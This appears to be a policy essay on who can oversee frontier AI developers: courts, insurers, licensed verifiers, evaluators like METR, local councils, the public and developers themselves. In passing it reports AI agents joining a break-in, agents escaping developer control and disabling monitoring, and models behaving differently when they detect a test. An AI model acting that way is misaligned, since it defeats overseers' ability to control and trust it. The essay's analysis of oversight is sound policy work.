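In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners fail because much useful knowledge stays with people on the spot, such as a shipper who knows which vessels are sailing half-empty. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing what caused the shortage. By the same reasoning, a hospital may notice that an AI model gives made-up drug doses, or a bank may notice that one leaks passwords, long before a national agency does.

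Hayek's argument works less well for catastrophic risk. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, but the risk of an AI disaster has no price unless a court or an insurer attaches one. Much of the relevant knowledge is also concentrated in a few companies that have reasons to keep it to themselves.

The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom studied government by many overlapping authorities, which they called polycentric. In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared neighbourhoods served by the large Indianapolis police force with similar suburbs with their own small forces. Residents of the suburbs generally reported better service. Later research in 80 metropolitan areas found that small and medium-sized forces did well at patrolling, while crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale. The best size for an authority therefore depended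 on the task.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom described communities that had shared pastures, fisheries or water for centuries without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let families send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The official who caught offenders kept half of each fine. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions and that users could help change, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that began small, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Higher authorities also had to respect the community's right to organise, and larger systems needed several layers of government.

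AI meets few of these conditions. Törbel's villagers could count their neighbours' cows, and anyone who ruined the pasture would suffer too. Most people whom an AI disaster would harm cannot inspect a model and do not help write its developer's rules. Small penalties work when offenders have time to learn from them, and they may not have that time if the first serious offence does irreversible harm.

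Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters that stop infections, and software that is hard to hack. A hospital with secure software is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or a misaligned model. With defences like these, society also doesn't have to trust one authority with enough power to control everyone else's technology.

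However, attackers may get a new capability before defenders are ready. In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin supported legal liability for AI harms. In case that proved too weak, he also supported a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless international bodies approved their use every week. Although Buterin is a leading advocate of decentralisation, he thought the world might need a single control on computing power.

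Leicht, in *The New AI Policy Frontier*, sympathises with decentralised approaches but expects economic and political resistance. Companies have strong reasons to build systems that replace people rather than assist them, and governments dislike giving up control, especially over a technology with military uses. OpenAI's leaders have also argued for distributing AI's power widely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they compared AI safeguards to better roads and the enforcement of seat belt laws. But seat belt laws rely on a government to enforce them, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in wide distribution because it sells AI.

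The possible overseers differ in what they can find out and in what they can do about it:

| Who acts | Main information | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Harm that has happened, and documents they can demand | Damages, penalties and orders to change |
| Insurers | Past claims, and tests that customers accept | Higher premiums or no cover |
| Licensed private verifiers | Tests that their licence requires | Refusing a certificate |
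| Independent evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to show them | Public criticism |
| Local governments | Effects on land, water, noise and power | Refusing permission to build |
| Members of the public | Their own values and experience | Advice, or taking their custom elsewhere |
| Developers | Their own research and tests | Delaying their own models |

### Making developers pay

If a developer is liable for the harm it causes, it has a reason to use its own knowledge to find the cheapest precautions. Nobody has to tell it how to be safe, which is an attraction of liability that Hayek would have recognised.

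As with the developer in the opening example, this works only up to the value of the company. A firm worth $10 billion that ran the same 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in harm would face at most $100 million in expected damages, while the expected harm would be $10 billion. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in 1986, using the term "judgment proof" for a defendant too poor to pay for the harm it does.

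Compulsory insurance reduces the problem. Suppose the law required the firm to carry $50 billion of cover. If the 1 percent risk were annual, an insurer would expect to pay out $500 million a year and would charge at least that much. If better testing halved the risk, the premium could fall by $250 million a year, so the firm would have reason to spend up to that amount on tests. But no insurer could cover the full $1 trillion. The broker Aon put the capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, at roughly $700 billion in 2024.

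Insurers have sometimes been good inspectors. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it covered, and it could learn from many explosions. Insurers have no similar record of AI catastrophes to learn from. In late 2025, the Financial Times reported that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies, which would leave them no reason to inspect for those risks.

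American nuclear power offers a way to enlarge the pool. Operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of every reactor in the country contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. This gives each operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they created an institute to inspect one another's plants. Frontier AI developers could share losses in a similar way. But the nuclear law also caps the operators' liability, so the public could bear any losses above the cap.

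The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that when a company causes a small accident, courts should also charge it for the risk it took of causing a large one. Suppose a careless practice has a 20 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. If a court could collect only after the small accident, it would have to add $50 billion in punitive damages to cover that expected harm, because the company would have only a 20 percent chance of having to pay.

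The firm worth $10 billion could not pay this, but the largest developers might. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut in November 2026. Liability may therefore restrain established developers better than new ones. However, the punitive award in the example is 500 times the actual damage. The Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that few awards of ten times the damage or more would be constitutional. A jury would also have to estimate a risk that experts cannot measure.

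### California's suit against OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in has given courts a chance to act after a limited accident. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its work. He also claims that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, an old legal term for conduct that harms a whole community.

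The complaint alleges that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. It also says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

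The penalties could be trivial, depending on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The suit names two OpenAI entities, so if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer who read a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that it wants the company to install monitoring and secure testing environments too. Those measures matter more for safety than the penalties, because they could prevent the next accident. But a judge without the staff of a specialist agency would then have to decide whether a test environment is secure.

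Courts can demand information that a company would rather not give. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena before suing, but his office says the company has left detailed questions unanswered, the Los Angeles Times reports. The suit also uses OpenAI's own disclosures, including its admission that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. A developer that expects its safety reports to become evidence against it may publish less, unless the law requires it to report.

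Bonta sued OpenAI even though he had short-term reasons not to. California attracted $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. But the break-in had alarmed the public, and suing an unpopular industry may win votes, so the lawsuit does not prove that he is unusually far-sighted.

Other states have acted too. Florida sued OpenAI over the dangers of ChatGPT in June, before the break-in, and PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. In August, Alabama issued a subpoena about the break-in, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes 15 states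 demanding information together. The Ostroms admired this kind of overlapping authority. A company that wins over one attorney general still has to deal with the others, some of them from the opposing party.

The weakness of courts is that they act late. Researchers had firmly linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but no state sued the tobacco industry until Mississippi did in 1994. In 1998, 46 states reached a settlement worth more than $200 billion.

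### Private inspectors with public licences

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want private inspectors to act before the harm occurs. Their 2023 paper *Regulatory Markets* describes a system with three parts:

1. A government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of some kind of accident.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome.
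3. It requires developers to buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete for customers.

The private regulators could pay high salaries and update their methods quickly, while elected officials would still make the main value judgement. The government could take away a regulator's licence if that regulator's customers had too many accidents.

Versions of the idea have reached legislatures, but none of the main ones had become law by early December 2026. California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if a licensed private body certified their models. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, two of the federal bills for licensing or blocking frontier models, would rely on independent organisations for the checks. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations,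 according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Competition could improve the inspectors, or it could corrupt them, since a developer may prefer the inspector most likely to approve its models. Suppose an inspector earns $20 million a year from each of five developers. If it fails a dangerous model, that developer leaves and the inspector loses $20 million a year. If it passes the model and the government discovers the mistake, it loses its licence and all $100 million a year. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, its expected loss from passing the model is only $10 million a year. The chance of discovery would have to be above 20 percent for failing the model to make financial sense. If the danger is a rare catastrophe, the government might see no sign of a mistake for years.

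An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that better rules can make auditors report more truthfully. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported that dirty factories met the legal limits. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a reform on some of 473 factories, chosen at random. They assigned each chosen factory an auditor at random, paid the auditor from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits, and the factories reduced their pollution.

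A similar rule for AI would stop developers from choosing their verifiers, but it would also remove much of the competition that a regulatory market depends on. Repeating an AI test is also harder than remeasuring smoke from a chimney, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Still, assigning and paying verifiers centrally is a simple safeguard that legislators could adopt without knowing which tests are best.

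### What an evaluator can see

Independent evaluators already examine frontier AI developers, though no law requires it. METR, a nonprofit, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research matters for oversight because it leaves everyone else less time to respond to each new model.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of its access to Anthropic. The company shared test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and figures on computing power. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true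 figure were 1.3 times or three times. It attributed most of the speedup to AI.

Outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed supporting evidence, but it could not publish that evidence.

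Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The redactions also protected commercial secrets, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. A government could have experts with security clearance read the full version. Thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena it.

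METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic, which gives it access. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

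METR still depends on developers' goodwill. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that developers give it access to their models and free use of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier trial with several companies, in which any company could withdraw without the public finding out until it approved the use of its private information. If a company with bad results can leave silently, the published results will make the industry look better than it is. METR also acknowledged in a 2025 review that its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game them.

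Anthropic has since offered better terms. In October it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design. UA.News reports that they may also say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified. Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, conducts narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

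These terms make it much harder for Anthropic to hide a problem from METR. But METR cannot stop a model, and a developer that refuses to let evaluators in faces no penalty except suspicion.

### The town that says no

Local governments have a stronger sanction, because a developer cannot train a large model without somewhere to put the computers. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Of that, $18 billion was blocked and the rest was delayed. It counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed over the next three months.

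In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center project after residents objected to its demand for water and electricity. That autumn, Microsoft withdrew a proposal in Wisconsin and Google withdrew one in Indianapolis. These were victories for residents over some of the world's richest companies. The victories fit Olson's theory, because people who live beside a proposed site have a large personal stake and can fill a council meeting.

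A refusal in one place seldom stops a project everywhere. After Tucson refused a project, the developer redesigned it to use less water and pursued it on land outside the city. Suppose a company has ten suitable sites and each locality independently has a 60 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Because the company needs only one approval, opponents can block it in most places without reducing the number of models it trains.

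Councils also lack the information to judge an AI model, and their planning powers concern land. They can ask a data centre's developer for quieter fans or a payment towards new power lines, but a council that demanded safety tests for the models inside would probably lose in court.

### Letting the public write a model's rules

Citizens could instead influence how models behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. They made suggestions and voted on one another's, casting 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles, or constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution.

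They then trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, so public input did not make the model less capable, at least at that size. The public's model also showed less bias on all nine social characteristics tested, including age, disability and race.

The effect on products was small. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, respect for disability rights. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, asking more than 1,000 people from 19 countries to judge model responses, and changed some of its published rules where participants disagreed with them. Both companies chose the questions and decided which answers to use.

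A deeper problem with collecting preferences is that it leaves out people's reasons (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, *Full-Stack Alignment*, 2025). A vote shows that one group ranks free speech above removing harmful posts and another does the reverse, but without their reasons it does little to help them find an answer both could accept. Citizens' assemblies do better because their members have to argue with one another.

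Public input is best suited to questions of value, such as how a chatbot should discuss politics or when it should refuse a request. Developers cannot use it to find out whether a model will follow its constitution when nobody is watching.

### Six weeks of restraint

Developers know more about their models than any outsider does, so their own restraint could in principle be the best-informed oversight. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay.

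Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, WPXI reports, although the conventional view of companies suggests that investors would punish such caution. One day's price can move for many reasons, but the rise is hard to reconcile with a belief that shareholders will never tolerate caution.

Amodei also expects good conduct to spread through competition, in what he calls a "race to the top." When new employees choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that applicants may name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race too.

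The delay itself will probably do little to slow the technology, because it covers one company's next model and rivals can keep training theirs. It may do more for the safety of Anthropic's own model, because six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if the rest of the industry doesn't slow down.

In the same essay, Amodei calls for mandatory testing and a way to block models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards, so he does not treat voluntary restraint as enough.

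### When one developer can undo the rest

Suppose three developers would reach a dangerous capability in 12, 14 and 15 months. If the first waits six months, that delays the capability by only two months, because the second developer reaches it in month 14. If the first two wait six months, the delay is three months. The delay is six months only if all three wait. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a long delay by one of them mostly changes which company gets there first.

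The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, while Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Supporting a general slowdown commits a company to little, because it can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

Still, each developer that takes care makes an accidental loss of control less likely, even if another developer is reckless. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 1 percent chance of losing control of a model and causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9 percent. If four of them cut their own risk to 0.1 percent and the fifth does nothing, the chance of a disaster falls to about 1.4 percent.

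Misuse is different because criminals can choose which company's model to use. If four companies refuse to let their models help design a biological weapon and a fifth allows it, criminals will use the fifth company's model. Losing control of the most capable model could also cause more harm than several smaller accidents combined, so the calculation above may overstate the benefit of partial restraint if the reckless developer is in the lead.

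### Which tasks need a common authority?

Many tasks can therefore remain with many overseers. Evaluators can look for different faults, courts can compensate victims, and companies can protect their own systems. If one overseer makes a mistake or misses something, the others' work is still useful. Variety also helps because nobody yet knows which methods are best. These tasks are like the patrols in Ostrom's police research.

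A common authority is needed where a single exception would defeat a rule's purpose. A ban on releasing models that help make biological weapons must cover every developer capable of building such a model. Minimum security standards must also cover them all, because a thief needs to steal only one copy of a model. So must any slowdown meant to give the world more time. National law can bind domestic developers, but a foreign developer can still undo the result, so these rules eventually need agreement between governments. Someone must also have the power to make companies give evaluators access, because under a voluntary system evaluators will learn most about the companies with the least to hide.

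A single authority can be responsible for these tasks without doing all the work itself. Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, a government could set a limit for everyone and leave the testing to several private bodies, as long as developers could not choose the most lenient one.

Most of the other instruments also rely on government. Insurers depend on the courts, private verifiers need a law that sends developers to them, and a town's power to refuse a building comes from its state. Bottom-up oversight can correct some of a legislature's failures, but it cannot replace the legislature entirely.

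It can, however, draw on laws that earlier legislatures passed. California could sue OpenAI under its existing rules on nuisance and unfair business practices, without a new AI law. This is a considerable advantage when Congress is slow. An industry must persuade a majority to repeal an old law, but it often needs only a minority to block a new one.

Industries sometimes get legislatures to shield them from lawsuits. After more than 30 American cities and counties had sued gun makers, Congress barred most such suits in 2005. It could do the same for AI developers, perhaps by protecting any company that passed a federal safety test. If the test were weak, developers would be shielded from lawsuits without having made their models much safer.
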